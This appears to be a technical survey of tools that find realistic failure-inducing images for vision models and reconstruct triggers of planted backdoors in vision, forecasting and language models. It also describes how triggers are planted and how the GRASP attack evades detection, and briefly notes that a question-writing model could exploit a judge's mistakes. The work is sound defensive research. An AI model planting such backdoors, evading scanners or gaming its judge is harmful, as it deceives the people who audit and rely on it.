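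With both methods, a person has to interpret the patch, think of a real object and try it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this process in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their tool, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), uses synthetic patches to search for natural images that affect the classifier in a similar way.

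The program first trains 30 synthetic patches for a pair of classes and keeps the ten most effective. It runs these through the target model and records the activations of the second-to-last layer. This list of numbers is the patch's embedding. It does the same for 265,457 natural images of objects, scenes and surfaces. It then compares each natural embedding u with each synthetic embedding v by cosine similarity:

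cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

A value near 1 means the two images produce nearly the same pattern of activations, even if they look different to a person. Before comparing images, the program gives less weight to activations that vary a lot among the synthetic patches, since these are less likely to explain the patches' shared effect. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps three quarters of its weight, while one whose standard deviation exceeds its mean gets no weight. The program also gives more weight to patches that fooled the classifier more.

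The program then screens the 300 most similar natural images. It excludes any image for which the wrong class is among the classifier's top ten answers, since that image might actually show the wrong class. It pastes the others at random positions into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most raise the classifier's score for the wrong class. With one paste per photograph, screening takes 15,000 runs of the classifier, while testing the whole collection this way would take about 13 million. The program embeds the natural images only once and reuses the results for every pair of classes.

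SNAFUE found working patches for all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each ImageNet class with the five that the target, a ResNet-18, most often confused it with. Many of the results are easy to put into words. A pasted cat makes the network classify an envelope as a carton, and pasted children make it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. The researchers attribute these two errors to biases in the training data. Other errors, such as treating black and white birds as evidence of a killer whale, seem to come from how the network represents images.

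Of the 50,000 natural patches from this experiment, 6.9 per cent fooled the classifier in at least half of the photographs. For comparison, the researchers screened patches cut from photographs of the wrong class itself, and 10.4 per cent of those met the same threshold. SNAFUE's patches thus worked about two thirds as often as patches that actually showed the wrong class. Screening random natural images in the same way would test more directly what the embedding step contributes.

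The tool did much worse when the two classes had little in common. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects, because people wear clothes and a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for something else is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded in at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did.

### What the generator can't draw and what it may hide

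A generator can produce only features it has learned. BigGAN and the classifiers in these experiments were trained on ImageNet, so a feature missing from that dataset is likely to be missing from the patches too, even if it would fool the classifier. At the imaginary recycling plant, a generator trained without images of newsprint would be unlikely to reveal that newsprint makes a battery look like paper to the classifier. Pushing the latents beyond their usual range can produce unfamiliar pictures, but these tend to be harder to describe.

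SNAFUE has a similar limit, since it can only return images from its collection, and it may miss some relevant ones there. Making 64 synthetic patches instead of four had little effect on the quality of the natural ones, probably because the synthetic patches were redundant. Casper and colleagues warn that such redundancy could leave some weaknesses undiscovered. Some results are also hard to explain. The patches that made one breed of brown dog look like another included brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was unclear which of these mattered.

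Even a patch that is easy to describe may work through a pattern that people can't see. The clothing experiment is consistent with this, since synthetic patches worked but the natural images most similar to them did not. The natural images may instead have failed because the collection lacked the right ones or the search overlooked them.

Experiments with diffusion models provide clearer evidence of hidden patterns. These newer generators start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce a picture. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the first attack to use one, DiffAttack, converts a photograph into the model's latents and adjusts them with the classifier's gradients. Another approach generates a new picture from scratch, adding the classifier's gradients to the denoising steps. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025)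 compared pictures made with and without these gradients. The two sets looked almost the same, but the classifier got only the pictures made with the gradients wrong. A tester who tried to explain these errors by what the pictures visibly show would be misled.

Collins and colleagues changed the search in two ways to bring out visible features. They averaged the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, much as feature visualization does. They also steered the diffusion model towards a prompt that names both classes, such as a banana and a burger. The transformations alone did not reliably produce natural-looking errors.

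Testing the pictures on other classifiers is one way to check the result, because classifiers are more likely to share a mistaken association than a sensitivity to the same faint pattern. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, pictures made with plain gradient guidance fooled eight other classifiers 39 per cent of the time on average, while NatADiff's pictures fooled them 64 per cent of the time. Both methods fooled ResNet-50 itself in over 99 per cent of attempts. These figures count any answer other than the intended true class as an error, so pictures that really show both objects could inflate them. Collins and colleagues also report that visible artefacts raised the success rate when the attack targeted random wrong classes on the largest classifier.

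Realistic images do not always help explain a failure, because a tester looking for the cause needs a feature that people notice. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), for example, uses a generator to make patches that preserve the texture of the original photograph so that people overlook them.

### Searching for words instead of latents

Some recent tools search for a text description from the start and use a text-to-image model to turn it into an image. Because the search can change only the words, it is far less able to build a hidden pattern out of individual pixels.

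*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) describes a method that needs no image optimisation. It looks for neurons in CLIP that respond to unrelated concepts, such as dogs and elephants. To make CLIP mistake a cat for a dog, it writes descriptions of cats that include elephant-related words and uses a text-to-image model to generate images from them.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose the words in an image prompt. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the target classifier scores the image. Each step is differentiable, so the program can use the score to adjust a small set of numbers that influence which words the language model picks. The search takes about ten minutes per class. A vision-language model then captions 50 of the resulting images and writes a report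 on the classifier's apparent biases.

In one test, DEXTER examined the five internal features that a classifier relied on most for "dog sled", and none of them included a sled. The researchers also added the most prominent cue from each report to the image prompt, which raised the classifier's activation. This resembles a copy/paste test, but with generated pictures instead of photographs. If the cue were "harness", for example, the diffusion model might also add dogs and snow, and these could be what raised the activation.

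People rated DEXTER's bias reports at about 4 out of 5, but they already knew which biases the training data contained, so the ratings are weak evidence that DEXTER can reveal unknown biases. An experiment on real photographs is more convincing. An ordinary classifier, trained to tell whether hair was blonde using data with few blonde men, was only 47.7 per cent accurate on the group it handled worst. Carnemolla and colleagues used words produced by DEXTER to pick out the neglected photographs and retrained the classifier to do better on them. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 91.3 per cent, slightly above the 90.0 per cent achieved by a method that had the true group labels. Average accuracy fell from 94.9 to 91.7 per cent.

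Unlike DEXTER, which needs the classifier's weights, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only its output probabilities. At each step, a diffusion model generates an image from the current prompt, and the classifier returns the probability s_t of the chosen class. The program compares s_t with a moving average of earlier scores to see whether the prompt is improving, and with a fixed threshold to see how far it has to go. If the average is 0.30, the new score 0.45 and the threshold 0.90, the prompt has improved by 0.15 but is still 0.45 short of the threshold.

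UNBOX turns these two numbers into short written instructions. One language model uses them to criticise the prompt, and another rewrites it. UNBOX keeps a record of the best prompts and words so far, because without it the search tended to discard useful details or repeat itself. The final output is a ranked list of words for the class. Carnemolla and colleagues found that UNBOX, which has no access to gradients or training data, was competitive with methods that use the classifier's internals, including in tests for misleading associations between birds and their backgrounds.

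## Finding realistic images on which vision models go wrong

Vision models also make mistakes on ordinary, unaltered pictures, so users can run into these failures without an attacker. Many recent tools look for such mistakes in vision-language models, which take an image and a text as input and answer in words. One common mistake is object hallucination, in which the model reports an object that is not in the picture.

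The usual test for this is POPE, a benchmark whose questions cover 80 kinds of object in photographs from COCO, a labelled collection of everyday scenes. Recent models rarely fail it. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) argues that such small collections miss failures in unexpected settings and can't show whether an error is a one-off or part of a pattern. The tool it introduces searches billions of web images instead.

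### DASH: from a query to clusters of real photographs

DASH starts with the name of an object, such as "dam". It looks for groups of similar photographs that contain no dam but make the target model answer yes when asked whether it can see one. The search begins with 50 queries per object, which DASH can produce in two ways.

In the first version, DASH-LLM, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without showing it. This version needs only query access to the target model.

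The second version, DASH-OPT, starts from the same descriptions but turns each into a picture with a diffusion model. It then adjusts the diffusion model's input, C, to minimise

−log p_vlm("Yes" | q(C), question) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C)))

Here q(C) is the generated picture, p_vlm is the probability that the target answers "Yes", and p_det is the confidence of an object detector, a separate network that locates named objects in images. Without the detector term, the search could produce a picture that contains the object. If p_vlm and p_det are both 0.9, the loss is 2.4. If p_det falls to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.16. DASH-OPT needs gradients from the target, the detector and the diffusion model, so it requires white-box access.

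From here on, both versions work the same way. For each query, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images, as measured by CLIP, from the web collection ReLAION-5B. It keeps an image only if the target answers yes and the detector's confidence is no higher than 0.1. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each image it kept, leaving out near-duplicates, and applies the same two tests to them. This second round separates systematic errors from isolated ones. Finally, the program merges overlapping groups into clusters.

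Augustin and colleagues ran DASH for 380 objects on three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. On PaliGemma, DASH-OPT found 3,895 clusters and DASH-LLM found 1,892.

DASH-LLM mostly found errors that a person might guess, such as detecting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides, while DASH-OPT found stranger ones. PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard in pictures of beads, perhaps because leopard-patterned beads exist, and a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. One LLaVA-NeXT model detected beehives in portraits of women, possibly because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. For several of PaliGemma's errors, the researchers looked up the most similar photographs in COCO and in Objects365, which has 1.7 million images. None of those photographs produced the errors, so a test on either collection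 would probably have missed them.

Rewording the question made little difference to the LLaVA-NeXT models, which still answered yes about 80 per cent of the time across 11 phrasings. PaliGemma was less consistent, answering yes to only 31 per cent of the images when the phrasing was close to one from its training. Some of its failures therefore depend on the question as well as the picture.

The images also fooled models that were not used in the search, but at very different rates. On average, they fooled one Prismatic model 60 per cent of the time and an otherwise similar one with a different image encoder 43 per cent of the time. The rates were 18 to 19 per cent for two sizes of Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent for Llama 3.2-VL. A model could get a low rate just by answering "no" more often, so the researchers also measured how often each model recognised objects that were present. Qwen2-VL did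 so 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the Prismatic model that was fooled most, so a tendency to answer "no" can't explain its lower error rate.

Augustin and colleagues built a new benchmark, DASH-B, from the images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of its 1,341 pictures. PaliGemma 2, which the team had not used to choose the images, correctly answered no on 40.9 per cent of them, compared with 97.3 per cent on POPE.

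### GHOST: editing a photograph until the model sees something

DASH can report a failure only if the web collection holds several similar images that cause it. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) creates the images instead. It starts from a photograph without the object, on which the model correctly answers no, and searches for a slightly different picture on which the model answers yes.

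The search changes the photograph's CLIP embedding, c, to minimise

−log p("Yes" | question, Π(c)) + λ_clip cos(c, t) + λ_reg ‖c − c₀‖²

Π is a small network that translates a CLIP embedding into the target model's image representation. The vector t is the embedding of descriptions of the object, and c₀ is the embedding of the original photograph. The second term keeps the picture from depicting the object, and the third keeps the picture close to the original.

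Once the probability of "Yes" passes a threshold, a diffusion model uses the new embedding to redraw the photograph. The new image counts as a success only if the target answers "Yes" to it and an object detector does not find the object. GHOST takes roughly 10 seconds per photograph, about five times faster than DASH-OPT, because it needs gradients from the target but not from the diffusion model.

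GHOST succeeded on 2,816 of 9,423 photographs (30 per cent) across ten kinds of object when the target was Qwen2.5-VL. The rate was 28 per cent for LLaVA-1.6 and 32 per cent for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. In one example, the stem of a banana came to look slightly like the edge of a knife, and the models reported a knife.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also ran DASH on COCO, where DASH-OPT found only 42 images that fooled Qwen2.5-VL. This result is little evidence of which tool is better, because DASH was designed to search billions of images and COCO supplied 118,000. DASH also returns existing photographs, whereas a GHOST picture proves that an error is possible but not that a camera would ever produce that picture.

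### When the failure belongs to the tool

All these results depend on correctly identifying that the object is absent from the image. If the diffusion model draws a small knife and the detector misses it, the target model is right to answer yes, but the tool wrongly counts the answer as a failure.

Image generators often produce pictures that don't match the prompt. For example, standard diffusion models prompted for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair often produce a darker-skinned man with black hair (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SafeFix*). A tester who relied on the prompt would wrongly count it as an error when the classifier called this person a man. *SafeFix* therefore uses a vision-language model to check each picture for the requested attributes and discards those that fail.

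DASH limits the problem by using generated pictures only as search queries and taking its final images from the web, but it still depends on the detector. To measure the detector's errors, Augustin and colleagues inspected ten random images for each of the 380 objects in PaliGemma's DASH-OPT results. The object was present in 5.2 per cent of them, and another 7.8 per cent were ambiguous. Most of the errors came from a few objects. For example, the detector did not count trucks as cars and missed coloured eggs, so the results for those objects are much less reliable than average.

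They applied the same check to the 137 POPE photographs in which PaliGemma had supposedly hallucinated an object. The object was actually present in 25.5 per cent of them, and another 22.6 per cent were ambiguous. This can happen even if POPE's labels are mostly correct, because when a model makes few real errors, a small number of wrong labels can account for a large share of the apparent ones.

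The strict detector threshold also makes DASH likely to miss mistakes that the target and the detector share, because DASH discards any picture that fools both networks.

For GHOST, 40 people looked at random samples of the successful pictures and said whether they could see the object. They said yes in 13.7 per cent of votes on the Qwen2.5-VL pictures and 11.0 per cent on the LLaVA pictures, compared with 91.2 per cent on pictures that did contain the object, which were included to check that people were paying attention. In a second check, the researchers discarded any picture in which at least one of four detectors found the object, and GHOST still succeeded on 22.7 per cent of 1,419 photographs.

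Pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5 per cent of the time. This may mean that the models share a weakness, but a picture that half-shows a knife would also make many models answer yes. The human votes are therefore better evidence than the transfer rate. The same doubt is stronger for an extension of GHOST that targets properties and relations, such as whether a bottle is made of glass. It succeeded 32 per cent of the time on average, but it used no detector or equivalent check, so the edits may have turned some of the bottles into glass.

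*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) measured how common false findings are. Its tool needs only query access to the target model. It alters photographs by changing an image generator's internal representation of them, rephrases the accompanying text, and records every case in which the target's answer stops matching the reference. A recorded case may be a false finding because either change can alter the correct answer, as when a paraphrase turns "two dogs" into "some dogs".

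A judge model is given the original input and its correct answer. It first decides whether that answer still holds for the new input, without seeing the target model's reply, and then decides whether the reply is wrong. Of 148,314 apparent failures, the judge confirmed 81.7 per cent. In 14.8 per cent, the correct answer had changed, and the rest were invalid, undecided or correct replies in different words. Human reviewers agreed with 89 to 95 per cent of the confirmed failures, depending on the task. Together, these figures suggest that about a quarter of the apparent failures were false, unless the judge also rejected many real ones.

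Duan and colleagues also controlled for damage by the generator, which can change a photograph's colours or blur its lettering even when the tool makes no edit. They used the reconstructed photograph as the starting point, and dropped it if the reconstruction had changed the correct answer or the target model no longer answered correctly. For failures that appeared only when image and text both changed, they tested each change separately to check whether the combination was responsible.

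### SpuriVerse: confirming the cause with paired images

Even a genuine failure doesn't show what caused it. If a model answers that it is raining in a sunny picture of a person with an umbrella, the umbrella seems the obvious cause, but something else may have misled the model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, test suspected causes with pairs of generated images, using only the models' answers.

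The study began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue and named the likely cue. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these diagnoses, correcting the cue where necessary. For each accepted diagnosis, a language model wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without it. Stable Diffusion generated ten images from each description, and people checked that the images matched.

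The researchers kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 cues. This tests cause more directly than finding photographs that happen to contain an umbrella, but ten images per group is a small sample. If a cue had no effect and a model answered correctly half the time, chance alone would produce a drop of at least 30 points about 13 per cent of the time, and a cue needed to pass on only one of the three models. Human reviewers had already vetted the cues, so most are probably real, but some may not be.

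Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. On the 124 original photographs, none exceeded 37.9 per cent accuracy, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 15.3 per cent is unfairly low because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. That selection does not directly explain the other models' below-chance scores.

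Training on the generated images helped Qwen2.5-VL resist cues it had not seen in training, raising its accuracy on held-out photographs from 35 to 78 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81 to 67 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on such cues to answer ordinary questions correctly.

### Agents that test their own hypotheses

In SpuriVerse, people decide which cues to test. Other tools give this work to an agent, a language model that can run programs and choose its next step from the results. Rott Shaham and others introduced an early example, MAIA, in 2024. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a step in which the agent, SAIA, checks its own conclusion. SAIA needs the target's scores but not its gradients.

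SAIA receives a concept, such as "teddy bear", and can generate images, edit them, retrieve high-scoring photographs and run the target on any of them. When it reaches a conclusion, such as that the target gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings, a separate language model writes prompts for teddy bears with and without such a setting. If the target's scores for the two sets of images don't differ enough, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts again. In this example, it found that images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, and revised its explanation.

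Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models they had built to depend on a known attribute. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent. When the dependency was strong, a language-model judge that compared both agents' descriptions with the true dependency picked SAIA's about 60 per cent of the time. When a model required two attributes at once, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

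When run on existing models, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Such findings need careful interpretation, because a generated teacher outside a classroom may look like any other adult, in which case a lower score is reasonable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor generated images and the agent's expectations can distort the results. SAIA did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron.

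Two tools from 2026 search for weaknesses without starting from a named concept. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a loop that keeps a list of suspected weaknesses in a small vision-language model. It samples more often from image sources on which the model has failed, but reserves 35 per cent of its sampling for exploration. Over several rounds, the loop rewrote every suspected weakness on the initial list and added categories that the list had not covered, including unnecessary refusals and garbled arithmetic.

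*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to write questions about images, rewarding it when a second model answers them incorrectly. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. A vision-language model judges the answers, so the question writer could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Image generators as the target

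Testers can also search for failures in text-to-image models using only prompts and the resulting pictures. *FineGRAIN* (2025) groups user complaints into 27 kinds of failure and tests each with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts. People label every picture, so the error rate of a vision-language model acting as judge can be measured. *FailureAtlas* (2025) automates the choice of prompts by searching combinations of objects and attributes.

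Both approaches need someone to list the possible failures or the objects in advance. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by comparing real photographs with pictures generated from the same captions. They pass both sets through an image model and a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, and calculate for each feature k

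δ(k) = σ(mean activation in generated pictures − mean activation in photographs)

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no difference. The researchers flag a concept as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and as exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Across four generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

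The tester needs access to the internals of the image model and the autoencoder, but not to those of the generator. The image model and autoencoder also produce the scores, so a low score might mean that they failed to recognise a bird feeder in a generated image, not that the generator left it out. A person can look at the images to find out which happened for any one concept, but not for all 32,000.

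## Reconstructing the trigger of a planted backdoor

A tester who suspects that a network has a planted backdoor can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for inputs that produce the suspected behaviour. This is called trigger inversion. The search resembles the one for an adversarial patch, but patches also fool clean networks, so finding an input that works doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The tester also has to show that one particular error is suspiciously easy to cause.

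### The smallest patch for each class

Wang and others published the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It treats each class t in turn as the possible target of a backdoor and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to t. A pattern, Δ, holds the patch's colours. A mask, m, gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the photograph) to 1 (use the pattern). The search minimises

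E_x [L_CE(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t)] + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the target model, x is a clean photograph and L_CE is the cross-entropy for class t. The last term adds up the mask values, so it roughly equals the number of replaced pixels. The tester needs white-box access and a set of clean photographs, but no example of the trigger.

In a clean network, a patch that makes the network assign every photograph to one chosen class has to outweigh many different objects, so it is usually fairly large. A backdoored network has been trained to output the target class whenever one small mark is present, so the patch for that class should be unusually small.

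Suppose a classifier sorts waste into 20 materials, and the median mask size is 100 pixels. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the 20 sizes from that median, is 15. One class, paper, needs only 25 pixels. Its anomaly index is

|25 − 100| / (1.4826 × 15) ≈ 3.4

The factor 1.4826 makes the deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. It therefore flags the class "paper", whose mask and pattern are the reconstructed trigger.

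The test's reliability depends on the number of classes. If the mask sizes in a clean network were independent and normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of being flagged, and a network with 20 classes would have about a 37 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With only two classes, the test can't flag either, because both always have an index of 0.67, however different their masks are.

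The smallest working patch may also differ from the planted trigger. It may cause the error by covering the object, or consist of scattered pixels that nobody would have planted. TABOR, which Guo and others also published in 2019, adds terms to the objective to exclude such patches. Some penalise scattered masks and stray colour outside the mask. Another requires the network to classify the photograph correctly when the masked region is blank, which rules out patches that work by hiding the object. A further term requires the network to assign the patch alone to the target class. Casper and colleagues later tested whether people could recognise planted triggers in TABOR's output.

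A compact patch can also work as a trigger on a network that nobody has tampered with. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, encountered this problem in TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors in many kinds of model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls such weaknesses "natural Trojans". They come from mistaken associations, such as between cows and grass, and cause many false alarms.

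Ex-Ray, a TrojAI tool, tries to tell planted triggers from natural differences between classes. It finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes in clean photographs, then finds the neurons through which the suspected trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably a natural difference. Adding Ex-Ray raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25 per cent.

Neural Cleanse is also slow because it runs a full search for every class. K-Arm, another TrojAI tool, cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods by concentrating on the classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. Object detectors are even harder to scan because the tester must also consider many possible positions in the image. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round with a limit of ten minutes.

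### Triggers that are not small patches

A trigger can be a photo filter, which changes every pixel. Neural Cleanse would need a mask covering the whole image to reproduce it, but its penalty discourages large masks, so the target class may look no different from the others. Some triggers also change from one image to the next. A slight warp, for example, moves different edges in different photographs, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it. Such a trigger's effect on the network's internal features may stay constant even though the pixel changes differ.

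FeatureRE searches for that effect. It relies on the observation that inputs containing the trigger share a component in the network's internal activations that is separate from the features of ordinary images, so it looks for changes to the image that produce such a component. FeatureRE detected backdoors with 93 per cent accuracy in tests that included warped images. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern. For instance, a trigger that covers every pixel may involve only a few wave frequencies, so its mask is small when the image is expressed in frequencies. Across eight kinds of attack, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked 95.6 per cent of the time on average.

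A trigger can also have two parts that do nothing separately. In some backdoored vision-language models, the failure appears only when a certain patch is in the image and a certain word is in the question, so a search over images alone gets no signal from the correct patch. TIJO searches for both parts at once, which raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

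Attackers can also make the search harder. Gradient-based inversion works partly because a backdoored network responds similarly to slight variations of its trigger, which gives the search a broad target. The GRASP attack makes the response change more sharply around the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

### Recovering triggers from forecasting models

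A detector can correctly flag a model even if its reconstruction looks little like the real trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 European Space Agency competition that measured the quality of the reconstruction directly. The models in the competition forecast spacecraft readings. Operators have to retrain such models regularly, which gives an attacker repeated chances to plant a backdoor. An unusual manoeuvre or a gradual change in the data can also look like poisoning, so engineers need to see the trigger's shape to judge whether it is hostile.

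The 217 teams received 45 models, each with one trigger, along with a clean model and clean data. Each trigger T was a pattern of 75 time steps, added to one or more of three channels of readings X. The poisoned model f repeats the pattern in its forecast:

f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T

The score was the average error of the reconstruction as a share of the trigger's range. A perfect reconstruction would score 0, but an all-zero trigger had an error of only 0.173. The organisers' baseline, adapted from Neural Cleanse, was only slightly better at 0.150. The winner scored 0.044, and only half of the teams did better than the all-zero trigger.

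One difficulty is that the empty trigger satisfies the equation perfectly, since adding nothing to the input adds nothing to the forecast. The winner, who entered as AmbrosM, therefore used an objective that rewards a large change in the forecast as well as an accurate copy of the candidate trigger. After gradient descent on this objective, the program repeatedly replaced the candidate δ with the response it caused:

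δ ← f(X + δ) − f(X)

This step leaves the true trigger roughly unchanged, and repeating it may bring a nearby candidate closer each time. A poor starting point could instead lead back to zero, which the step also leaves unchanged.

AmbrosM correctly assumed that a person had designed the triggers, and tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, to find good starting points. The teams also knew the trigger's length and that the model would copy it, which a tester usually wouldn't know. The winning score is therefore evidence that accurate reconstruction is possible with a good prior, but it gives little idea of how well the method would work on an irregular trigger of unknown length.

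### Words that compete with the trigger

Tokens can't change gradually the way readings and pixels can. A language model's vocabulary can hold 150,000 tokens, which gives more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers (Li, Yang and colleagues, *CSO-LLM*, 2026).

Two TrojAI tools, DBS and PICCOLO, avoid this problem by replacing the unknown word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and using a gradient to adjust the weights. The mixture may cause the failure even if no single word does, so DBS gradually pushes the weights towards a single word. PICCOLO instead checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, without trying to recover the exact trigger.

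Ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes a clean classifier towards "positive", so a search for words with this effect will find many unrelated to any backdoor. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small classifier of film reviews. They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each moved negative reviews towards "positive". The token "seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "effective" and "adept".

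Their tool, CSO-LLM, ranks each candidate text z by

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λC_t(z)

M_t(z) is low when adding z makes the model favour class t. C_t(z) measures whether z changes the model's internal activations in the direction from other classes to genuine examples of class t. Words like "magnificent" do this because their meaning is positive. The trigger hardly does, because it changes the model's answer in a different way. With C_t(z) as a penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

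The tool then builds longer phrases. It keeps the 20 best candidates, adds every possible token to each and tries the tokens in different orders, stopping when the score no longer improves by much. Li and colleagues tested it on one-token and three-token triggers, with ten poisoned models in each setting. It recovered the one-token trigger in eight to ten of the ten models, and between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens for the three-token trigger. With 22 tokens recovered, it must have found the whole phrase in at least two and at most seven of the ten models.

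The penalty helped most with the longer trigger. On a four-billion-parameter model that sorts questions by topic, the search recovered the one-token trigger every time, with or without the penalty. For the three-token trigger, the search with the penalty recovered 25 of the 30 tokens under one kind of poisoning and all 30 under another, compared with 5 and 8 without it.

Longer triggers also make the search slower. By Li and colleagues' formula, searching for triggers of up to three tokens takes about 101 times as long per class as scanning single tokens. Searching one model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes took 1,400 minutes on a single graphics processor. A faster version, which searches over the continuous numbers that represent tokens, took 20 minutes, but it detects a backdoor without returning a readable trigger.

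An attacker who knows about the penalty could choose a trigger with the same meaning as the target class. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for "positive", neither version detected any of the ten models. But the attack was less stealthy, because other positive words often set off the backdoor too.

### Searching when the output is also unknown

CSO-LLM works on language models that answer with one token from a fixed list, so the tester can try every answer in turn. A general-purpose model can produce any text, and the tester may not know the trigger or its effect.

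BAIT, a tool from the TrojAI programme, searches for a backdoor's planted output rather than its trigger, so the tester learns what the backdoor produces but not what sets it off. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence strengthens the links between its words. If the tester adds the sentence's first token to ordinary prompts, the model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for continuations with unusually high probability. It averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted text-search methods. It doesn't need the model's weights, and its developers also tried it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

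In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for the trigger without knowing the planted output. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When the scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model often produces fragments of those examples. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper on the method, reports that it can often extract a complete example with its trigger, prompt and planted output.

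The scanner then inserts notable pieces of the leaked text into ordinary prompts and scores their effect. One score uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another rather than to the rest of the prompt. The other score is the entropy of the output. For example, the entropy is 3.9 when 50 next tokens are equally likely after an ordinary request, but it falls to about 0.1 if a trigger raises the probability of one of them to 99 per cent. The result is a ranked list of likely triggers.

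A candidate can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and that in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words different from the trigger can also activate a planted backdoor. This makes a working trigger easier to find, but a phrase that works may not be the one the attacker chose.

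Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs no gradients because it only runs the model forwards, but it needs the model files, so it can't scan a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. If the trigger makes the model write insecure code, many different outputs are possible and the entropy falls less. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested on that task.

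### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

The scanner can't reconstruct a trigger if the model doesn't leak the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's first step on a model they had trained to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 512 short texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. They tested only one backdoor and didn't run the scanner's later steps. The trigger was also a theme that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise.

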